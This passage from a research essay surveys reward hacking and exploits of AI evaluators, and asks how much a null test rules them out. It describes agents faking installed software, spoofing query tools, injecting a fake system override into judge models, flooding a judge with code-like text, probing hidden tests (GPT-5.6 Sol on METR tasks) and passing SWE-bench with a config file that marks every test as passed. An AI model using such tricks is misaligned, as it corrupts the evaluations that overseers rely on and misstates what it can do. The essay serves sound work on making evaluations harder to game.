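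Zhong and colleagues point out that an attacker who hasn't seen the code could arrive at the same idea by thinking about how speedups are measured. Their catalog of published exploits includes a milder version, in which programs switch on faster, less exact arithmetic for themselves and switch it off before the reference runs. At least nine of ten sampled results from the public archive of CUDA Agent, a system trained with reinforcement learning to write CUDA programs, match this pattern.

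Optimizers also tampered with the standard of comparison before language models existed. In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, and the evaluator treated the missing files as a perfect match for every program. A null test would have scored zero at the start of the experiment, but presumably full marks after the deletion.

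The KernelBench catalog contains simpler exploits too, such as always outputting zeros on tasks where the right answer is always close to zero. Another returns memory that the program never filled in, which may still hold the answer the reference has just computed. A null test would catch the zeros and might catch the unfilled memory, depending on how the computer reused it. So even within one benchmark, fixing everything trivial candidates expose would leave other exploits open.

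### SETA task 1219

SETA is a collection of tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. In task 1219, a server has to take screenshots of web pages at three screen sizes, although it has no screen. The agent must install and set up a virtual display so that a standard query tool lists all three sizes. Zhong and colleagues had frontier models attack the task blind, and the models found three independent ways to pass without setting up a working display:

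- They built empty software packages with the names of the required ones, so that the system reported the real software as installed.
- They started a dummy process that looked like the display program, and added files that made the startup script appear to have succeeded.
- They replaced the query tool with a script that prints the three expected sizes.

(The paper's main text describes the three somewhat differently, as a fake tool, altered test files and an answer written directly into the output.)

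All three exploits are adversarial. Each produces evidence that the evaluator relies on, and an evaluator that took a screenshot at each size would reject them. The attackers could shape their exploits to the evaluator without seeing its code, because the task description names the query tool and the output it should give, which is enough to guess what the evaluator will look for.

Each of these exploits works without the others, so checking that the query tool is genuine still leaves two ways to pass. In the KernelBench case, by contrast, blocking any one part would have stopped the exploit. An agent that does nothing uses none of these exploits, so it scores zero whether the evaluator has all three faults or none.

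### A constant answer that wins 86.5% of comparisons

A null test can miss simple exploits as well as complicated ones. For example, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", their name for a program that gives a constant output.

Their main target was AlpacaEval 2.0, which gives a model 805 instructions. For each one, a judge (a November 2023 version of GPT-4) picks the better of the model's answer and a reference model's answer. The main metric is the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Since a null model never responds to the instruction, a human judge would give it a win rate of zero.

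Zheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write plain constant answers meant to persuade the judge, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. The answers claimed, for example, to be accurate, relevant and complete, and one told the judge which answer to choose. A builder who had tried them would reasonably have concluded that the judge was not easily swayed.

The judge receives a form with the instruction and the two competing answers in labeled fields. The researchers then wrote a constant answer that imitated those fields, so that the judge mistook part of it for a new comparison between two blank answers to an instruction that asked for nothing. Because the blank answers were identical, the judge tended to pick the one listed first, and the researchers had arranged the labels so that this counted as a win for the constant answer. They also made the trick work when the benchmark swapped the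 order of the two real answers.

Finally, the researchers added opening text and improved it with a random search, which changed the text a little at a time and kept changes that made the judge more likely to choose the response. For AlpacaEval, the search took 384 steps and used ten instructions from a public dataset, because they assumed that a cheater could not see the benchmark's instructions. They repeated the attack on two other benchmarks with the same judge.

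| Candidate | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed constant answer | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| The same with optimized opening text | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified model at the time | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's length adjustment, which was meant to make the benchmark fairer, raised the designed answer's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8% because the answer was short.

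The designed answer is adversarial by the second-team test, since Zheng and colleagues had to write a different version for each benchmark's form. It is narrow among texts, because hardly any constant text would have this effect, but not among tasks, because it beats the reference model on most of the 805 instructions. The design and the search are not quite a compositional pair, because only the search needed the other part to work against this judge. The design won 76.8% without the optimized text.

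"Trivial" can therefore mean that a candidate is simple or that it is easy to find. The usual null candidates are both. The winning answer on AlpacaEval is just as simple, since it doesn't depend on the question, but people had to study the judge's form and run a search to find it. The SETA exploits are more complex, involving fake packages, processes and tools, but blind attackers found them from the task description. A builder who reports that "constant answers score below 1%" has tested only the constant answers that were easy to think of.

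The judge in these experiments is now an old model, so the 86.5% does not show how a current one would perform against the same text. But later work has found other weaknesses in language models used as evaluators. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena accepted an empty reply, an exploit that required no design. In the AlphaEvolve experiments, the evaluator contained a cheap language model, and the search itself produced the attack.

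In that experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind a particular door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

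Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that is logically certain to win $110. It earned only $83 on average, because the models playing the guards mishandled questions of the form "would you say yes if I asked you...". Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began to address the language model instead of the guard it was playing. In its notes, it described this approach as prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in text the model is supposed to treat as data. The average rose to $96, then $98, then $103, and reached $110 with a message disguised as a system override that ordered the guard to tell the truth.

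This exploit is adversarial but not compositional, because almost every change of wording earned a little more than the last, so the search could reach it step by step. A guard who always lied would have ignored the order, so the final program doesn't solve the puzzle. An earlier program did solve it, but the evaluator marked it down by $27.

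## How much search it takes to find an exploit

AlphaEvolve won the guard puzzle with a fake override that nobody would have guessed on the first try. It reached the override in small steps. An optimizer has an advantage over a builder's spot check because it makes far more tries and uses the score of each one to choose the next.

### Independent tries

Take the number of tries first, and suppose that nothing is learned from one try to the next. If a single try lands in the exploit region with probability p, then n tries all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

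1 − (1 − p)^n.

The toy sorting grader, which checks only length, order and sum, gives a concrete value for p. The input is again (42, 7, 93, 15, 60), and each submission is five whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99. Of the ten billion possible lists, about 54.3 million add up to 217, the sum of the input, and 491,579 of those are also in order. Only one of these is the right answer, but the grader accepts them all, which is about one random list in 20,300.

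| Random lists submitted | Chance that the grader accepts at least one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 20,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% |

A builder who tries 100 random outputs will almost always see them all rejected, while someone who draws 100,000 from the same distribution will almost always find an exploit, without using a better search method. If each output has a small probability p of being an exploit, the chance of finding at least one in n tries depends almost entirely on n times p, so an exploit a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many tries. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/p tries, which here is 61,000.

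Repeated sampling also affects how far to trust the candidate that finally passes. Suppose each try has probability p of being an exploit and probability q of being a right answer, and sampling continues until the evaluator accepts a candidate. The accepted candidate is an exploit with probability p/(p + q), no matter how many tries it took. If p is one in a thousand and q is one in ten, about 1% of accepted candidates are exploits. If the task is so hard that q is one in ten thousand, the figure is 91%, even though the evaluator is equally leaky. More computing power does not lower this probability. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) traces this limit to earlier work by Stroebl and colleagues on resampling programs until they pass their tests.

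### What feedback adds

An optimizer that learns from its scores can raise p as it searches, so it doesn't have to rely on luck. Search pressure is how far the optimizer has moved from its starting distribution toward high-scoring candidates.

Partial credit makes an exploit easy to find. If the sorting grader gave a list in the right order more points the closer its total was to 217, a search could start from 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which the null test has already shown to fail. Each try would raise or lower one randomly chosen number by one and keep the change if the score went up. One in ten of the possible changes raises the last number, which always improves the score until the total is right, so each step takes at most ten tries on average. The 217 steps together take at most 2,170 tries on average, and the search will almost certainly end at one of the hundreds of thousands of wrong lists that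 pass.

The climb is only about nine times faster than guessing here, but the gap widens quickly with longer lists. For twenty numbers with a typical total of 990, a random list passes about once in 140 billion billion tries, while the climb needs fewer than 40,000. It starts from the rejected all-zeros list and takes less than a second on a laptop.

An evaluator that returns only pass or fail offers no such slope, so feedback helps only after the first success. A common method for training language models draws a group of answers to the same task, say eight, and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose an exploit has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each answer, and each training round in which it appears doubles its odds. After 14 such rounds, the model produces it more than half the time, whereas sampling without training would leave its chance at one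 in 10,000.

The same method has two limits. Training can't reinforce an exploit until it has appeared in an answer, and if it appears in one answer in 10,000, only about one group of eight in 1,250 will contain it. The model also learns nothing from a group whose eight answers all get the same score, whether right or wrong, because none is above average.

### Exploits that appeared late

The best-known older case comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and the seekers scored otherwise. The reward included no term for using boxes or ramps.

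After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders took 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps at the edge of the playing area. Baker and colleagues expected the learning to end there, but at 380 million games the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it across the floor to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it.

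Whether box surfing counts as an exploit is debatable, since it breaks no rule of the game but depends on a movement rule that nobody had meant as a means of transport. A person who reviewed the first 300 million games would have seen no sign of it. The number of tries only partly explains this, because box surfing became worth learning only after the hiders had started to lock the ramps away. The opposing team kept changing which behaviors earned reward. Scale also mattered, since the default training setup took 34 hours to reach the ramp-locking stage, and runs that used a quarter as much data or less in each update never reached it.

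Search pressure comes from model size as well as training time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each flawed reward, measured the true reward separately, and varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a threshold where the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

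Such a switch occurred in one of the traffic tasks, where the agent controls some of the cars on a ramp that joins a highway. The goal is to keep everybody's journey short, but the flawed reward is the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to the traffic. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down to let others merge, so the average speed rose even though the people on the ramp never finished their journeys.

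This exploit is simple, and a null test with a driver who just brakes would probably have exposed it. The small networks still did not find it, so an evaluator that looked sound with every agent up to a certain size would have failed with the next larger one.

### Evaluators as rewards for language models

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, gives agents tasks on a simulated phone, such as answering a question about the user's contacts. Its evaluator compares every action that changes something with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as email addresses and uses a language-model judge for free text. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, used an early version of this evaluator as the reward for reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit the judge. In search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts, the agent filled that message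 with increasingly complicated code-like text. The text contained no answer but overwhelmed the judge, which accepted it. *ARE* (2025), the earlier paper on the underlying platform, reports that this happened in the team's early training experiments.

Froger and colleagues describe two checks of this evaluator. In the first, they altered reference solutions in ways known to keep or destroy their validity, and confirmed that the verdict changed only when it should. This goes well beyond a null test because the altered solutions are close to correct ones, but the researchers concede that it catches only behavior somebody anticipated. In the second, they compared the evaluator's verdicts with human labels on 450 runs by various agents. The evaluator agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successful. They do not state whether the exploited version had gone through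 either check, so we can't conclude that an evaluator with 99% precision was exploited during training.

It would be unsurprising if none of the 450 runs contained this exploit, because they came from agents that had not trained against this evaluator, and such agents have no reason to send a user a page of nested conditions. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 evaluators for robots, accordingly treats an evaluator's agreement with a fixed set of labels and its behavior under a search for wrongly scored inputs as separate measures.

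Froger and colleagues give no figures for how the exploit grew, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give such figures for another kind of evaluator in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and a language model decided which items the answer satisfied. They trained once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular checkpoints, a panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades never entered the reward.

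The researchers measured the share of rubric items newly credited by the training grader since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Newly credited items that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
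| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader wrongly credited 10% of medical items and 20% of science items. Those percentages count all items, while the ones in the table count only new credit, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the grader's 83% agreement with the panel gave little reason to expect that two thirds of the new credit late in the medical run would be undeserved. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

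The panel also consists of language models, so its verdicts are not ground truth, but HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical answers, supports them. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with the strong grader was still rising at the end. Even so, when frontier models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the strong-grader model, because the untrained model's were more accurate and concise, though less complete. The rubrics rewarded the presence of content and mostly left out what makes an answer bad, so even a perfectly accurate grader could not penalize most faults.

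### An exact measure of the truth

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a panel by using a task whose true score a computer can calculate. An access rule allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can list every smallest set of features that determines the decision. The model's true score combines precision (the share of the features it named that matter) with recall (the share of the needed features that it named).

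One of the flawed evaluators checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Under that rule, naming more features never lowers the score, and naming all ten always passes. After 150 training steps, the model's explanations scored 0.940 with this evaluator on held-out cases, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In two runs, the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. One late explanation named eight features when three decided the case. If those three are the complete set, recall is perfect and precision is 3/8, for a combined score of 0.55.

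Training on the exact score for the same number of steps raised that score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, so the model was able to do better than it did with the flawed evaluator. How much the flawed evaluator lowers the true score is uncertain. On a second software setup, it again lowered the true score in all ten training runs compared with exact training, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, and none held up.

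### Lists instead of rules

In these experiments, the score diverged from the truth early on. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the two agreed for half the training. The model sees descriptions of trains, some labeled eastbound and some westbound, and has to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The evaluator checks whether the rule gives every train the right label, so a list naming each eastbound train also passes, even though it contains no rule.

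To tell a real rule from a list, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and applied the same answer again, since only a real rule still works under new names. They then trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the original evaluator as its reward and one with the renaming check. In the first run, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250 of 500, so an engineer inspecting the run at step 200 would have found nothing wrong. After that, the reward kept climbing while the score under renaming leveled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. No gap appeared in the second run.

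Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 such tasks to finished models. The table covers the 250 hardest, and its counts of real solutions are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Real rules | Lists that passed | Lists as a share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 125 | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 110 | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 58 | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 20 | 0 | 0% |
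| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 184 | 96% |

The last column is the p/(p + q) of the sampling formula. GPT-5 nano almost never finds a real rule for these tasks, so nearly all of its accepted answers are lists. On the 250 easiest tasks, where it solves 99%, it never submitted a list. GPT-5 finds real rules far more often and submits them. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more real rules but also more lists, whose count over all 1,000 tasks rose from 0 to 32 to 84. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that models spend some of the extra computation looking for shortcuts. The evaluator gives no feedback while a model is reasoning, so this is not search pressure in the strict sense. The habit would have to come from earlier training or from a guess about how the answer will be graded. Some of the lists were written to look like general rules but named particular cars.

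A list of eastbound trains does little more than repeat part of the question. Unchanged input is one of the usual trivial candidates, and trying it here would have exposed the flaw in a minute, just as a constant answer naming all ten features would have exposed the flaw in the access-rule evaluator. These two experiments therefore measure how strongly training pulls a model toward a flaw that is easy to find. Gaia2's nested code and the surfing seekers are better evidence that an optimizer can find exploits a sensible builder would not have tried.

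### Flaws that training did not exploit

Training does not always find a flaw in the evaluator or make it worse. The most careful negative result comes from Zhang, who used MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, and a later project added around a hundred more for each. Zhang fixed the analysis plan in advance, then trained the same small model on 250 of these tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with only the added ones, in five paired runs of 400 steps.

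The original tests rewarded some wrong programs and inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed the added tests, a little under half had real bugs, and the rest failed because of quirks in the tests. But the share of such programs was already at its long-run level in the first steps of training and did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. On new tasks, the model trained with the added tests was ahead by only 0.2 points, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results, except that the share of false positives declined in one of them.

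The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that training with the leaky tests rewarded errors the models would have made anyway and added no new ones. This is probably because a bug that passes one task's three tests doesn't help on the next task, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce a general strategy. In the largest group of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. By contrast, padding an explanation, listing the trains or mentioning the right topic works on many tasks, so each success reinforces the same behavior. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than those that companies train, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models.

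The access-rule experiments contain several more cases, each with a different cause. One evaluator checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Any reason passed, so it let through more bad explanations than any other evaluator. But the model stated the right decision nearly every time, so all the answers in a group scored the same and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal. The model's true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714. This protection is unreliable, because in a second run on the other setup the true score fell as much as in the runs with the padded explanations, and the reward stayed near its maximum throughout.

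Other flaws did not change the order of the candidates. One evaluator used an outdated access rule with a clause missing, and its scores were far too low, yet the model trained on it ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact score. Training of this kind compares answers with one another, so lowering every score by the same amount still leaves the better answer ahead. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the share of pairs in which an evaluator scores the worse answer higher predicted harm better than the size of its errors did.

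A model can also be too weak to benefit from an exploit. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, started with a true score of 0.672, the evaluator that rewarded padding did it no clear damage. After more preparatory training had raised that starting score to 0.764, the same evaluator lowered the model's true score by 0.087. This resembles the thresholds in the traffic simulator, and it is a reason to distrust a test that finds no exploit if the model tested is weaker than the one that will eventually be used with the evaluator. Length of training can matter in the same way. Helff and colleagues found no lists in 1,000 answers from OLMo-3 32B, an openly published model, but 13 from its successor, which had the same setup and longer reinforcement learning.

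Sometimes optimizing a flawed reward also raises the true one. One of Pan and colleagues' flawed rewards for the Atari game Riverraid favored staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them points. A few found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. Another Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. Pan and colleagues list it among the four harmless rewards, but when they trained on it for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell.

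Results like Zhang's give little reason to leave a known flaw in place, because the model eventually trained against the evaluator may be larger or train for longer. This is one argument for looking for flaws before training starts, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the length of a task

Current agents can also do much of the searching within a single attempt. They can run programs, look through files and sometimes submit intermediate versions for a score, so one final candidate may be the result of hundreds of tries.

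In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

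The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR calls none of the three a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range for which METR's tasks are reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The lowest could be wrong in either direction, even though it looks like the cautious choice. It would be too high if METR failed to detect some cheating, and too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly but used the exploit because it was available. METR adds that the wording of the prompts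 and task instructions may influence how often a model cheats.

METR could not tell from the tasks how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, so it looked at benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it judged that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

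## How much assurance a passed null test gives

If a null test returns only zeros, the evaluator gives no credit for an empty answer or an idle agent, so an agent that scores 35% must have done something that those candidates don't do. τ-bench didn't provide this assurance. Kang (2025) points out in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that a do-nothing agent beats OpenAI's o3-mini on that benchmark.

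An evaluator that passes a null test may still be open to an exploit that the test didn't include. The more exploitable evaluators the test would have caught, the more a pass should reassure the builder.

### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose a builder thinks a new evaluator is as likely to be exploitable as sound, and the null test catches one in eight exploitable evaluators and never flags a sound one. Out of 160 such evaluators, 80 are exploitable and the test catches ten of them. Of the 150 that pass, 70 are exploitable, so a pass lowers the probability that an evaluator is exploitable from 0.50 to 0.47. If the test caught half of the exploitable evaluators, 40 of the 120 that passed would be exploitable, and the probability would be 0.33. Both catch rates are illustrative.

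In general, if e is the probability before the test that the evaluator is exploitable, and c is the share of exploitable evaluators that the test catches, Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a pass as

e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + 1 − e).

| Probability before the test | After a pass, if the test catches 1/8 | If it catches 1/2 | If it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
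| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

Running several trivial candidates helps less than it seems to, because in practice their results overlap. Five candidates that each catch one in eight evaluators would together catch about 49% if their results were independent. But an evaluator that rejects an empty file because it contains no number will also reject a file containing only the word "hello".

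The starting probability matters as much as the catch rate, and it depends on whether the question is about a whole benchmark or a single task. For a whole benchmark, a starting probability of 0.5 may be generous to the benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor that produced a working exploit for each of the ten popular agent benchmarks it audited. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in an earlier Berkeley audit of eight benchmarks, an exploit agent scored 100% on six without solving a task.

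For a single task in a carefully built benchmark, the probability that the grader is exploitable can be much lower. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model attack 62 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, once without access to the tests and once with it, and confirmed exploits on two. That is a lower bound, since a better attacker might have found more. Still, if only 3% of a benchmark's graders are exploitable, a passed null test on any one grader adds little assurance, because that grader was already unlikely to be exploitable.

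### Zero hits in n random tries

Some builders submit hundreds of random candidates. If none of the n candidates passes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n, with 95% confidence, on how often such candidates would pass.

The rule follows from the chance that n independent tries all fail, which is (1 − p)^n if each try passes with probability p. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

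A builder who submits 300 random lists to the toy sorting grader and sees them all fail can conclude that no more than about 1% of random lists pass. This is correct, since the true figure for the example input is one in 20,300. But a program that returns four zeros and the sum passes every time. The rule of three bounds only the pass rate for the source the builder sampled, so it cannot show that no exploit exists. To show that, the builder would have to check all ten billion lists or prove it from the grader's code.

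Even when null answers from the sampled source rarely fool the evaluator, a large training run may still produce many exploits. If 3,000 null answers all fail, the upper limit on the exploit rate is 0.1%, so a run that drew a million answers from the same distribution could still contain a thousand exploits.

The rule does not apply to the usual null test at all, because its candidates are not a random sample of anything. If they were, five failures would rule out only pass rates above 45%. (The shortcut gives 60% here, because it is inaccurate for small n.)

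The rule is more useful when the sample comes from the system that the evaluator will score. Suppose a builder draws 300 answers from a model before training, inspects every answer that the evaluator accepts, and finds no exploits. The 1% limit then applies to that model's behavior, but only until training changes the model.

### Eight classes of flaw

Another way to judge a null test is to list the ways evaluators go wrong and ask which of them a trivial candidate could reveal. Wang and colleagues reviewed reported exploits of agent benchmarks and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. The last column shows in how many of their ten benchmarks a flaw of that class directly enabled the exploit.

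| Class of flaw | Why the evaluator accepts an exploit | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the evaluator share files or processes, so the agent can change how the evaluation runs | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Running the agent's input as code | The evaluator executes text that the agent wrote | 2 |
| Prompt injection of a judge | A judge model takes part of the answer for instructions | 0 |
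| Weak string matching | An answer counts as right if it merely contains the expected words | 1 |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | A check is missing, or an error does not count as a failure | 1 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The evaluator reads results from a place where the agent can write | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need, which make other flaws worse | 0 |

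The numbers add up to 14 because four benchmarks had two such flaws. The boundaries between the classes are loose. For instance, the paper uses SWE-bench Verified to illustrate poor isolation but lists the benchmark's main flaw as trust in untrusted output.

The same paper turns the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders. Under one item, builders run a null agent, which gives empty responses, on every task, and any score above zero counts as a gap in evaluation logic. The checklist thus links the null agent to one class, but the flaws behind the working exploits span six classes, led by poor isolation and trust in untrusted output.

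The classes are not equally common, and a null agent can miss flaws in its own class, so we can't infer a catch rate of one eighth. The paper's example of a gap in evaluation logic comes from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. If a submission crashed the scoring code, the evaluator recorded no score and did not treat the run as a failure. A submission had to be in the right format to get that far, and an empty one presumably is not. A null agent can also catch flaws from another class. For example, the WebArena judge that accepted an empty reply might equally count as a weak judge.

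The paper reports no null-agent scores for its ten benchmarks. All ten were exploitable, so the share that a null agent flagged would have been a direct estimate of how often null tests catch exploitable benchmarks, though from a small sample.

The way these exploits work suggests that a null agent would miss many of them because it doesn't take the actions they require. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, reads each score from a file in a folder the agent can write to, so an exploit can put a winning score there. A do-nothing agent leaves the folder alone, and the evaluator writes its own score as intended. NetArena, which tests agents on running computer networks, publishes 5,000 of its questions with their answers, but an agent that opens no files gains nothing from them.

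### SWE-bench and the empty patch

SWE-bench is close to a natural experiment because its construction guarantees that every task passes a null test. An agent gets a real bug report from an open-source project and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Each task includes tests that fail on the unchanged code and should pass once the bug is gone. An empty patch leaves the code unchanged, so it fails these tests. The reference solution is the original developers' fix.

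The empty patch fails whether or not the evaluator is exploitable, so its failure gives no information about exploits. In the formula above, the catch rate is zero, so the probability does not change.

Wang and colleagues describe a patch that fixes nothing but passed nearly every task in SWE-bench. Their detailed results for the Verified version, a screened subset, list all 500 tasks as passed. The patch adds one nine-line configuration file, which the testing software loads automatically and which changes every reported result to a pass. The benchmark runs its tests in the same container as the patched code, and before testing it restores the official test files but leaves other files that the patch has added. The evaluator then scores the patch from the reported results. An empty patch adds no file, so it could not have revealed this exploit.

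That exploit bypasses the tests, which may themselves have been good. Rajan examined the tests by having Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, write incorrect patches for 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and running each task's tests on them. The first version of the paper reported that the tests accepted an incorrect patch on 14 tasks, or 28.5%, a figure that Arunkumar and colleagues repeat. Rajan later compared how the accepted patches and the developers' fixes behaved. On three of the 14 tasks, every accepted patch behaved the same as the developers' fix, so the corrected figure is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

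Even the corrected figure depends on the attacker and on what counts as incorrect.

| Attacker, and what counts as an exploit | Share of the 49 tasks with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Empty patch | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, patch differs from the true fix on inputs named in the bug report | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 4, a human reader labeled the patch a hack | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 4, patch differs from the true fix on any tested input | 22.4% |
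| Sonnet 5.5, same rule, true fix withheld | 32.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5, same rule, part of the true fix shown | 57.8% |

The stronger model found such a patch for 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one of three runs. The higher figures probably include some correct patches, because a valid fix can behave differently from the developers' fix in cases the bug report does not mention. No person read the Sonnet 5.5 patches, and the sample covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. But even by the strictest count, about one task in twelve accepts a wrong patch, and all of these tasks reject the empty patch.

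An exploitable task does not necessarily inflate scores. Across 134 models, Rajan found an average pass rate of 63.5% on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in one run and 25.7% on the other tasks. Most of this gap arises because the exploited tasks are easier to pass, honestly or not, and the remaining evidence that weak tests raise scores is modest. Kang, however, reports that repairing faults in SWE-bench Verified changed 24% of the rankings.

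Other checks covered what models had submitted without being asked to attack. In SWE-smith, a public set of training data, Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 rewarded attempts, or about 6%. On the leaderboard of DeepSWE 1.1, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed 12 among 1,344 passing patches from five top models, or 0.9%. Language models served as the judges, and both figures are lower bounds. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts using different models and a different rule, so the true share could be much higher.

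A low rate of accidental exploits may be tolerable on a leaderboard whose entrants aren't searching for them. Reinforcement learning does search for them, because it reinforces whatever earns reward. If the wrong fixes share a habit that works on many tasks, 6% of rewarded attempts is enough for training to amplify it.

### Would more simple candidates be enough?

Many of the exploits in the literature needed no ingenuity, including GenProg's empty list, the explanations that named every feature and the lists of eastbound trains. A reasonable objection is that the usual null test tries too few candidates, and that a more varied set of simple ones would catch most exploits without a strong optimizer.

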